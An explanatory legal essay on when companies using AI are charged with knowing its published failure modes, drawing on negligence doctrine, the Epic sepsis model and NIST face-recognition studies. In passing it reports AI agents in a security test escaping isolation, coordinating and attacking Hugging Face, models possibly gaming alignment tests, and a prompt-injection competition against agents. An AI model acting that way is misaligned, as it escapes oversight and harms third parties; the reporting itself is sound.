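# When should companies that use AI be held to know how it fails? Constructive knowledge, published evaluations and the law

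## What does it mean in law to say that a company should have known?

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a person or company that would have had it by taking reasonable care, whether or not it actually knew. Courts use it to decide when a shop is liable for a spill that nobody reported, or a hospital for an unsafe routine that its managers never examined. It matters for companies that use artificial intelligence because researchers and AI companies often publish descriptions of how a system fails before a particular customer encounters the failure.

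A *developer* is an organization that builds or trains an AI model or system. A *deployer*, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website, uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers, usually without having built the model. A *failure mode* is a recurring, describable way a system goes wrong. For example, a chatbot has a failure mode if it misquotes an interest rate whenever a customer writes in French, but not if it misquotes the rate once. A *published finding* is a publicly available document that describes a failure mode: an outside evaluation, a developer's own report, an incident report, or the result of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

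In an invented case, a hospital group buys a triage assistant, software that ranks patients' messages by urgency. The vendor built the assistant on another company's language model. An outside evaluation reports that this model under-rates the urgency of messages written in Spanish. Four months later, a patient who wrote in Spanish comes to harm after the assistant ranked the message too low. By then, a nurse had complained about one such message, an IT analyst had seen the evaluation, and the group had declined the vendor's offer of a local test in the group's own clinics. The hospital group is the deployer, the vendor is the developer of the assistant, and the other company is the developer of the model.

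US law has half a dozen answers to the question of whether the hospital group knew, depending on the role of the word "know" in the rule being applied.

### The scale of mental states

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors that drafts model statutes and summaries of case law. Its Model Penal Code (1962) covers crimes, and its Restatement (Second) of Torts covers civil wrongs, including negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Neither text binds a court until legislators or judges adopt it. Many states rewrote their criminal codes along the Model Penal Code's lines, but Congress never did. A federal commission found 78 different terms for state of mind in the main criminal title of the US Code, according to *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), an overview for the Congressional Research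 Service. The grades below are therefore a common scheme, and the wording of the particular statute or precedent always takes priority.

A firm that rents out a van with failing brakes can stand for all of them.

| State of mind | What it takes | The van with failing brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Awareness of the fact | The manager has read the mechanic's report. |
| Willful blindness | Belief that the fact is highly probable, and deliberate avoidance of confirmation | The manager is all but sure that the brakes are going and tells the mechanic not to look. |
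| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk | The manager knows that vans of this age often lose their brakes, and skips the check on a busy weekend. |
| Reason to know | Possession of facts from which a reasonable person would infer the danger | Customers told the manager that the van is slow to stop, and the manager thought nothing of it. |
| Should know | A duty to find out, where reasonable diligence would have succeeded | Nobody complained, but the firm missed the yearly inspection that would have shown the wear. |
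| Strict liability | Nothing; knowledge is irrelevant | No inspection could have found the flaw, and the firm pays anyway. |

At the top of the scale, the test for knowledge differs for future results and existing facts. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knowingly causes a result only when aware that it is "practically certain to follow from his conduct", a phrase the American Law Institute (2021) quotes from the Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States*. Justice Elena Kagan's example in that case, which FindLaw reproduces, is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, knowing that he will hit someone even though he would prefer a clear road. For an existing fact, Foster explains, it is enough to be aware of a high probability that the fact exists, unless the person actually believes that it does not.

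An executive who had read the evaluation and believed it would know that the model under-rates Spanish messages, because that is an existing fact, but would not know, in this sense, that a particular patient was going to be hurt. For the injury, the evaluation could support a charge of recklessness, but only against someone who was conscious of the risk. An executive who had never heard of the evaluation cannot have consciously disregarded it.

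Standards below recklessness do not require awareness of the danger, and lawyers and litigants often confuse two phrases used in them, "reason to know" and "should know". Section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts separates the two. A person has "reason to know" a fact if a reasonable person would have inferred it from the facts that person already had, with no duty to find out more. "Should know" presupposes a duty to use reasonable diligence to discover the fact. In *Knapton Ex Rel. E.K. v. Monk*, a tenant's dog escaped from its kennel in July 2011 and bit a neighbor's daughter, then escaped again in October and bit her younger sister. The father sued the landlord and argued that she should have known that the dogs were vicious. Justice Rice (2015) held for the Montana Supreme Court that the father had used the wrong phrase, because the rule for landlords depends on whether the landlord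 knew or had "reason to know".

The landlord had inspected the house two or three times a month. By the time of the second bite, the tenant had faced criminal charges over the first for ten weeks. But no evidence showed that the landlord had heard of the first bite or the charges, and Rice dismissed the suggestion that she probably had as "mere speculation". She won without a trial. Under a "should know" rule, the court would have had to ask whether a careful landlord would have made inquiries, and she might well have learned of the bite from one conversation with the neighbors.

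Like those charges, an AI evaluation that nobody at the hospital group had seen would not count against the group under "reason to know", however easy it was to find online. It could count under "should know" if the group owed its patients a duty to look and a reasonable search would have found it.

The two phrases can also apply in sequence. In *Zdunek v. Thomas* (1934), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied an old rule that people who learn enough to prompt questions, and have the means of finding out but do not ask, are "chargeable with all the facts" that a proper inquiry would have shown. The nurse's complaint and the paper on the analyst's screen look like facts that should prompt questions, and the vendor's offer of a local test gave the group the means of finding out. Whether a nurse's or an analyst's information counts as the group's own is a separate question of imputation and collective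 knowledge, which have their own case law. Under the *Zdunek* rule, the law would treat the group as knowing whatever the test would have revealed. That could be worse or better than the published finding, since the assistant as installed might have ranked Spanish messages perfectly well.

### What turns on the grade

An ordinary negligence claim requires only that the company "should know". Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the test of reasonable care is objective, so ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, and an entire industry can fall short of the standard. He adds that the same theory would apply to people who use pretrained systems carelessly. But Choi also says, to the benefit of deployers, that a reasonable AI modeler need not incorporate cutting-edge research, especially where it is not yet well established in practice. A hospital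 group could argue that a four-month-old paper is research of this kind. The patient would reply that the group only had to read a report about a product it was already using on patients, not adopt a new technique.

Duties to warn often require "reason to know" of a danger, which is a stricter test than "should have known." Under section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a supplier must take reasonable care to warn users of a product's danger if it knows or has reason to know of the danger and has no reason to think that users will realize it. In the hospital case, that duty falls most naturally on the vendor, and an evaluation in the vendor's inbox would matter a great deal.

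The standard is higher still for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation in order to punish. Section 908 of the same Restatement requires outrageous conduct, arising from an evil motive or reckless indifference to the rights of others. States word the standard differently, but a company that merely failed to keep up with the literature would normally owe only compensation. Proof that a manager read the finding, understood it and carried on could increase both the likelihood and the size of the award.

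Most criminal statutes are at the top of the scale. When Congress does not state the mental element of a crime, courts presume that it meant to require one. Foster reports that this is typically at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. A company that should have known those facts but did not would not violate such a statute. The exceptions are "public welfare" offenses, which carry strict liability. To decide whether a statute creates such an offense, courts consider, among other things, how well placed the defendant was to learn the facts.

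Civil statutes can make the same distinction in their definitions. In the Kansas Legislature's *Notice; knowledge* (2021), part of the state's commercial code, "knowledge" means actual knowledge, while "notice" also covers a fact that a person has reason to know. A claimant who can prove only that the defendant had reason to know a fact will lose under a provision that requires "knowledge".

Under other statutes, the size of the penalty depends on what the organization knew. One that already applies to hospitals is HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which has four tiers of civil penalties. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), the lowest tier is for an organization that did not know of its violation while exercising reasonable diligence. The next three are for reasonable cause, willful neglect that the organization corrected within 30 days, and willful neglect that it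 left uncorrected. The original minimum fines per violation were $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $50,000. For penalties assessed since January 28, 2026, the first two are $145 and $1,461, according to the insurance broker Brown & Brown. HIPAA concerns patients' records, so ranking a message too low would not by itself violate it. The lowest tier is still relevant, because an organization that did not know of its violation gets the smallest fine only if it was diligent.

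### Why "chargeable with knowledge" is not yet "liable"

Even if a court treats the hospital group as having known of the failure mode from the day of publication, the patient has not yet won. A negligence claim has four elements, which Rice lists as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and damages. Knowledge bears mainly on breach, because it establishes what a reasonable defendant would have been reacting to.

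A patient who sues a hospital can usually show that it owed them a duty. Pennsylvania's law is a useful guide because its courts have dealt at length with what a hospital must know as an institution. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, Justice Zappala (1991) recognized four duties that a hospital owes directly to patients: to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, to select and retain competent physicians, to oversee everyone who practices there, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies. He added that the patient must prove the hospital had actual or constructive knowledge of the defect or procedure that caused the injury. A triage assistant could plausibly count as equipment, and the decision to rely on its rankings could plausibly fall under rules and policies.

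Breach is harder to prove, because Pennsylvania courts look for a failing of the institution rather than one employee's mistake. Judge Olson (2023), concurring in *Corey v. Wilkes-Barre Hospital Company*, discusses a 1995 case about a man who caught a staph infection after a hospital left an intravenous line in his hand for three or four days. The court threw out most of his complaints because they concerned individual errors, such as one doctor's decision to discharge him early. It let him challenge the hospital's rule that a line could stay in place for 72 hours, but he had to prove that the rule was inadequate, that the hospital should have known better, and that following the rule had caused him harm. The claim in *Corey* rested on one admission and one day's care, and it failed. The state supreme court declined to hear an appeal, according to Burns White (2024), the law firm that defended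 the hospital.

By that measure the nurse's complaint is weak evidence for the patient, because it concerns one message. The published finding is stronger, because a failure mode is by definition a pattern, and ranking every Spanish message with the same software is an institutional practice. The refused test may be stronger still. Olson describes an earlier decision that found constructive notice because adequate monitoring would have shown the hospital that a patient's care was deficient. The group can respond that the evaluation tested the model and not the assistant, and that a reasonable hospital might already have had nurses checking the rankings, in which case it breached no duty by continuing as before. Olson also stresses that this form of liability is based on fault and is not strict.

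The patient must also prove causation. Choi splits it into factual cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and proximate cause, which excludes injuries too remote or unforeseeable. The evaluation makes harm to a Spanish-speaking patient foreseeable, so the argument would be about factual cause. The patient has to show that something a careful group would have done in those four months would have got the message read in time. If the careful response was a six-month validation study, the finding came too late to help. If it was to have a Spanish-speaking nurse read every Spanish message from the following Monday, causation is much easier to prove, though the group could still show that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

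Last, the plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the law compensates. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence. If a nurse had spotted the message in time, the patient would have no claim, however much the hospital group knew. This requirement gives deployers outside medicine more protection, because courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss. A bank whose chatbot misleads customers about a loan might be held to know of a well-documented failure mode and still not be liable in negligence, so the customers would have to rely on contract or on a statute.

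## What do published evaluations and incident reports tell a company that uses AI?

The evaluation in the triage example is useful to the hospital group because it specifies the model, the language and the direction of the error. A deployer looking for published findings about its own system would seldom find one so precise. It would find developers' reports, outside tests, government tests and collections of news stories about AI accidents, often about a slightly different system from the one it bought.

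### Who publishes findings

The most readily available documents are *system cards* or *model cards*, which developers release alongside their models to report their own test results and list known weaknesses. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 gave wrong answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. These results gave companies good reason to reconsider letting o3 or o4-mini answer factual questions from memory. But the figures are little help to a bank that supplies the model with its current interest rates and wants to know how often the model will misquote them.

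Universities, nonprofits and security firms run outside evaluations, often of many models at once. One red-team study, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes a public competition in which contestants attacked 22 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection, which means planting instructions to make an agent ignore its rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, doing worst.

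Governments also test AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured face recognition software for years, and the UK's AI Security Institute examines some models before release. Not all of this work reaches companies that use AI. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but did not release it to the public, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

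The AI Incident Database, a public website, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, collect incident reports and rely heavily on press coverage. An incident report shows that a system failed outside the laboratory, but it cannot show how often the system fails, because nobody counts the times it worked.

Large collections of incident reports can still reveal patterns. For *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213. The analysis found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of those. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, such as the authority to switch the system off. The missing element was mostly technical for physical harms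 and for agents. A deployer could use these findings to check its own arrangements for stopping a system, but not to learn whether its chatbot is likely to fail.

A few incidents are documented much more fully. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security test got out onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published their own. According to Perez, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, so a company that uses its public products learns what such agents can do, but much less about how its own agents would behave.

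Like deployers, insurers need to know how often AI systems fail and have trouble finding out. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a shared incident database for the industry and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at NIST, modeled on NASA's system for aviation. They also report that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models. If so, a well-made evaluation of a single model could be relevant to thousands of deployers, and a defect in that model could hurt all of their customers.

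### How much developers leave out

Where no statute requires disclosure, developers decide what to disclose to deployers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major AI developers, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, which may explain some of the fall. The spread between the 13 companies is more informative than the average, with Stanford University (2025) describing three clusters at around 75, 35 and 15 points.

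According to the index, developers tend to publish risk evaluations but give little detail about method. Deployers need that detail most, because without it they cannot tell whether a test resembles their own use. Open-weight models have the same problem. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". They leave out the test method, the failures that testers observed and the conditions under which safety gets worse. How much a model card contains depends more on who developed the model than on how popular it is.

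Many models have no published safety result. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run private tests. A deployer that built on one of the other models after searching for results could truthfully say that it found none, which is a different position from not having searched.

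Developers disclose the least about agents, whose mistakes can do the most harm because agents take actions as well as answer questions. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, found that developers had published no internal safety results for 25 and that 23 had no third-party testing. Only four had their own system card. Developers had published known security incidents or concerns for five, and documented vulnerability to prompt injection for two, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

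### The sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

The best-documented published finding about a deployed AI system concerns a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model scored every patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals, offered the model, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

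Epic's information sheet gave the model an area under the curve of 76% to 83%. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss would get 50%.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test using scores from 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. The researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because an alert at that point is too late to help. The area under the curve was 63%.

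The practical results were worse than one would expect from that number. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

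Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explained that the model had, in effect, learned to predict the cases that doctors had recognized, at the time they recognized them. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he also said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two teams had used different definitions. A hospital that had read only Epic's sheet would have had accurate figures that did not show how well the model identified sepsis before doctors did.

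*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model found areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. To find out why performance varied, researchers at the University of Michigan and two other universities studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more complex patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

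Epic changed its sepsis model. In 2022, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from internal documents that the company was adopting a more commonly accepted definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally.

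| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, range across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new model was better on every measure at every site, but the sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to send an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The 60% also doesn't count patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic's model gives no reliable score for them. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42% there.

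Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still on the original, four years after the first study appeared. Some may have had good reasons to keep the original. It reached 0.84 at one of the four sites, and a hospital with similar patients might have tested it and been satisfied. A hospital that had never tested it could not give that reason. The 2021 study showed that the vendor's figures could not establish whether the alert worked at such a hospital, though it did not prove that the alert was failing there. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to check performance on its own patients.

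The AI Incident Database has an entry on the sepsis model, made up of press reports such as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). A hospital that read the entry would have learned of the problem, but it would have needed the study to see the definitions and thresholds that explain it.

### Face recognition and the choice of algorithm

NIST's work on face recognition gives deployers separate results for each developer's software, which are less common. In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a study of how error rates differ between demographic groups. They ran 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The images came from government files, including mugshots and visa applications.

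The study covered two uses. One-to-one matching confirms that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many matching searches a gallery for a face, as when police look for a suspect. In both, a false positive is a match between two different people. In a search, a false positive can lead to an innocent person being accused, and has already led to lawsuits and enforcement action.

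In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. On the immigration photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers instead had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests but does not prove that the mix of training photographs matters. False negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, differed much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

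That last result makes the study hard to summarize as "face recognition is biased". A company could have bought an algorithm with no detectable gap or one with a hundredfold gap, and the average would not have shown which. The NIST researchers concluded that owners should know their own algorithm and preferably measure it on their own images. NIST has since kept testing new algorithms and posting results for each one, so a buyer need not rely on the 2019 figures. But the buyer needs its vendor to disclose which algorithm and version the product uses, and the version submitted to NIST may differ from the one on sale.

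The images may also differ from those NIST used in 2019, which included no surveillance camera footage. A shop that compares blurry pictures from a ceiling camera with a list of suspected thieves could therefore expect a higher error rate than the published one, without knowing how much higher.

### Why the published rate is not the deployer's rate

Both cases show the effect of a different population and a different version. Versions change faster for language models than for hospital software. Outside testers may see a model before it is finished. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, received an early snapshot of one of Anthropic's models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). After release, developers adjust the model and the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns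 that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". It proposes attaching explicit conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold. Few published findings include such conditions, so a deployer has to work out for itself whether an earlier result still applies.

A deployer's instructions and tools also change the system. Telling a chatbot to discuss only the company's products could suppress a published failure mode altogether, while connecting it to customers' email could make a minor one dangerous. Most agents run on models that another company developed, and evaluations of the model alone do not show what happens once it can send messages or spend money. But only four of the 13 most autonomous agents in the AI Agent Index had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

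In the red-teaming competition that Zou, Lin and colleagues described, about 3% of attacks succeeded. This figure does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the contestants were trying to cause failures and most customers are not. But even a low success rate is alarming for a company whose agent reads email from strangers, since an attacker can keep trying. The figure is most useful as evidence that the attacks can work, and the company has to estimate for itself how many attackers it will face.

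Test scores can also make a model's behavior look better than it is. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game companies' alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.

Finally, some failures are never published. Developers can influence the scope, timing and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, and readers of public documents can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Other failures are missing because nobody has seen them yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can estimate how much it has yet to find.

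Li and colleagues build on the classic Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test sessions and sees 20 failure modes exactly once each. Failures seen only once are a sign that other, similarly rare failures remain unseen, and the estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new one is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A deployer with 500 sessions a day could then expect about ten on the first day to fail in ways no tester had recorded. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once the limit is low enough.

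The basic guarantee assumes that the test sessions come from the same mix of tasks as real use. It can be extended to cases where the mix differs, but only if someone knows how it differs, and the developer of a general-purpose model knows little about the patients of one hospital group. This limits what any rule about published findings could achieve. A deployer that had read them all would still not know about failures nobody had found, and some of those might appear first among its own customers.

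### Which findings a company could act on

A finding is specific enough to act on if a deployer can tell whether it concerns its system and what the deployer would do differently as a result. An exact error rate is less important. The 2021 sepsis study gave a rate that applied to one hospital, but any hospital with the same product could have used the study.

| Published finding | What a deployer could do about it |
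|---|---|
| The sepsis model missed 67% of cases at one hospital. | Compare past alerts with its own sepsis cases, and keep other screening in place. |
| A named face recognition algorithm produces many more false matches for some groups. | Choose another algorithm, or require other evidence before acting on a match. |
| Prompt injection works against a named agent. | Stop the agent from sending money or data without a person's approval. |
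| A model often gives wrong answers to questions about people. | Stop it from answering such questions from memory, or check the answers. |
| A model "may generate harmful content". | Nothing in particular. |
| One developer ranks above another on safety. | Take it into account when choosing a vendor. |

The last two rows are of little use as evidence about a particular harm. A general disclaimer covers every possible error, so it doesn't help a deployer decide which errors to check for. Company rankings have a different purpose. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had scored highest in a semiannual ranking, but the concern was with "existential" threats, so a bank could not infer from the ranking whether its chatbot would misquote a loan.

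The finding on questions about people is a harder case. It is specific about the model and the kind of error, but nearly every language model makes that error, and most deployers have heard of it. Whether a company should act on the finding depends on how it uses the model. The finding matters a great deal to a company that sells background checks, but hardly at all to one that uses the model to shorten its own meeting notes.

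The hospital group's evaluation belongs with the findings near the top of the table. It covered only the underlying model, but the group could tell from it exactly what to check. Staff could have taken a few hundred old messages, written each in both English and Spanish, run both versions through the assistant and compared the rankings.

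## When does published knowledge count as notice?

The hospital group could have compared a few hundred old messages in two languages within days, but it is harder to say when the law would have begun to expect this. *Notice* is information that obliges its recipient to act or inquire, or that fixes the date from which the law attributes knowledge. When the information is a published finding, a court has to decide when that date falls and how much of the work published by then the defendant should have found. English judges addressed both questions in cases about hospitals and factories in the 1950s and 1960s.

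### A warning that came four years late

On October 13, 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anesthetic left both paralyzed from the waist down. The hospital stored the sealed glass ampoules of anesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, so that the needle would not pick up germs from the outside of the glass. Phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see. Dr. Graham, the anesthetist, knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous and had inspected each ampoule, but he did not know that a crack could be invisible.

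In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the English Court of Appeal ruled against the men, accepting that competent anesthetists in 1947 would not have appreciated the risk. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The first warning in Britain appeared in 1951, in a book by Professor Macintosh.

Lord Justice Morris considered both what Dr. Graham knew and what he ought reasonably to have known, taking the medical literature of the time as a guide. Some hospitals dyed the disinfectant a deep color, which would have exposed any leak, and American publications had mentioned coloring it. But Dr. Graham had never heard of the precaution, and the only British paper found on soaking ampoules did not mention it. The judges did not blame him for missing the American references or the practice of other hospitals.

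Denning also considered what would happen after 1951, when the textbook told readers never to place ampoules of local anesthetic in alcohol or spirit. Hospitals that carried on after this warning, he wrote, "could not complain if they were found guilty of negligence". He did not need the remark to decide the case, so it is not binding, but in it he treated one publication as enough to put a whole profession on notice. The case for notice was unusually strong because the publication was a leading textbook, the injury was permanent paralysis, and hospitals could comply by stopping a practice.

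The textbook's warning named alcohol and spirit, and the Chesterfield hospital had used phenol, but Denning still treated the warning as covering the practice. That makes it harder for a hospital group to argue that an evaluation of a language model has no bearing on an assistant built on the same model.

### Keeping reasonably abreast

Few findings about AI have reached textbooks. Most appear in papers or online reports, and English courts have been more forgiving of defendants who miss those. In 1953 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim against Charing Cross Hospital in London by a patient left with paralysis after a routine procedure. The medical journal *The Lancet* had already reported that the procedure could cause it, but the court would not require doctors to read every article in the medical press. It said that missing a single article could be excusable, although ignoring a series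 of warnings might well be evidence of negligence.

The standard for employers comes from *Stokes v GKN* (1968). A factory worker died of cancer of the scrotum after mineral oil had soaked his clothes every day for years. The company knew that the oil could cause this cancer but neither warned its workers nor arranged regular medical examinations, and the court held it liable.

Justice Swanwick held that a reasonable employer could follow a general practice that had long been used without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge showed it was clearly bad. Where knowledge was developing, though, the employer "must keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer that knew more than most might have to take more precautions. Every employer had to weigh the likelihood and gravity of an injury against the cost and effectiveness of a precaution.

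GKN already knew of the danger, so the case did not depend on whether it had kept abreast of new knowledge. Later judges nonetheless adopted the passage, including in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a dispute about how much an average employer should know. The passage contains two duties, and a deployer can breach either one separately. A hospital group fails to keep abreast if it never looks for findings about its software. If it reads the evaluation within a week of publication but defers it to next year's software review, it has kept abreast but been too slow to act.

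### The journal in Manchuria

European product law starts from what anyone knew, not from what a reasonable person would have read. Under a 1985 directive, the producer of a defective product must pay for the damage even if the producer was not at fault. The producer can escape liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The British version of this defense referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued, arguing that Britain had turned strict liability into negligence.

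In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice explained that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced available, whatever the habits of the industry. The law presumes that the producer was informed, so what it actually knew is irrelevant. But the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. The Commission lost because it could not point to any British judgment that had misapplied the defense.

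The judges left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. The usual illustration, recounted in an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, comes from the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide. An American university's study in an international, English-language journal is accessible, but similar research by an academic in Manchuria is not if it is published in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. An English judge, Mr. Justice Burton, later applied the defense to blood infected with hepatitis C. According to a commentary on the judgment, he took the Manchurian example to be about unpublished research. On his reading, almost anything in print is accessible.

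This example is now dated. As the Mondaq article points out, anyone can find a Chinese paper and translate it in seconds, so a producer can hardly claim that it was inaccessible. The difficulty now is the number of papers. A search on measles and encephalitis returned a few hundred papers in 2000 and tens of thousands less than twenty years later, many of them unreliable.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of the Manchurian journal may be a report that is free online but that the deployer has no reason to connect with its product. In the triage example, the evaluation names the underlying model, but the hospital group bought an assistant with a different brand name. If the vendor never disclosed which model it used, a search for the assistant would not have found the evaluation.

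A new directive, 2024/2853, replaces the old one for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software and keeps a version of the defense, but it also counts knowledge that emerges while the product is still within the manufacturer's control, which matters for software that a developer keeps updating. Both directives apply mainly to those who make or supply products, so a hospital that only uses an AI assistant would normally face a negligence claim.

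### Gray teeth and the burden of proof

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) shows how a court assesses scattered literature. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic made by Lederle, for childhood infections from 1960, when she was a baby, until the end of 1963. Her teeth grew in gray. Lederle added a warning about tooth discoloration to another tetracycline in April 1963 but did not add one to Declomycin until December.

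Seven publications between 1956 and 1961 were relevant to the problem. Several reported that tetracycline accumulated in the bones and teeth of laboratory animals. One, from 1959, described 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses, 40 of whom had dark stains on their teeth. Feldman's expert said that Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert replied that the human cases all involved sick children on massive doses, that Declomycin had been on sale only since 1959, and that permanent teeth forming that year would take two and a half years to appear.

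Justice Schreiber, writing for the court, held that a company has constructive knowledge of whatever information it could reasonably have obtained, if a prudent person would have acted on it. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers would be enough. Schreiber also cited decisions under which drug makers must warn before anyone has definitively established the cause.

The court did not have to decide whose expert was right about the 1950s papers, because Lederle had written to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on November 16, 1962, proposing a warning on all its tetracyclines. It then sold Declomycin without one for another year. The FDA had told the company that there was "practically no specific clinical evidence" against Declomycin itself, but this did not excuse Lederle, because its own letter had covered the whole family of drugs. The court ordered a new trial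 because the trial judge had looked only at what Lederle knew in 1960, when the treatment began. Even if the company was not at fault for the doses taken in 1960, it could still be liable for those taken in 1963.

A date that moves in this way makes more sense for deployers than the fixed one that often applies to manufacturers. Under the Florida Statutes' *State-of-the-art defense for products liability*, for example, a jury in a design case considers the state of knowledge when the manufacturer made the product, not when the injury occurred. A hospital group uses its assistant again with every message, so the natural date for judging its knowledge is the day the assistant ranked the injured patient's message, even if nobody could have known of the problem when the group bought the assistant.

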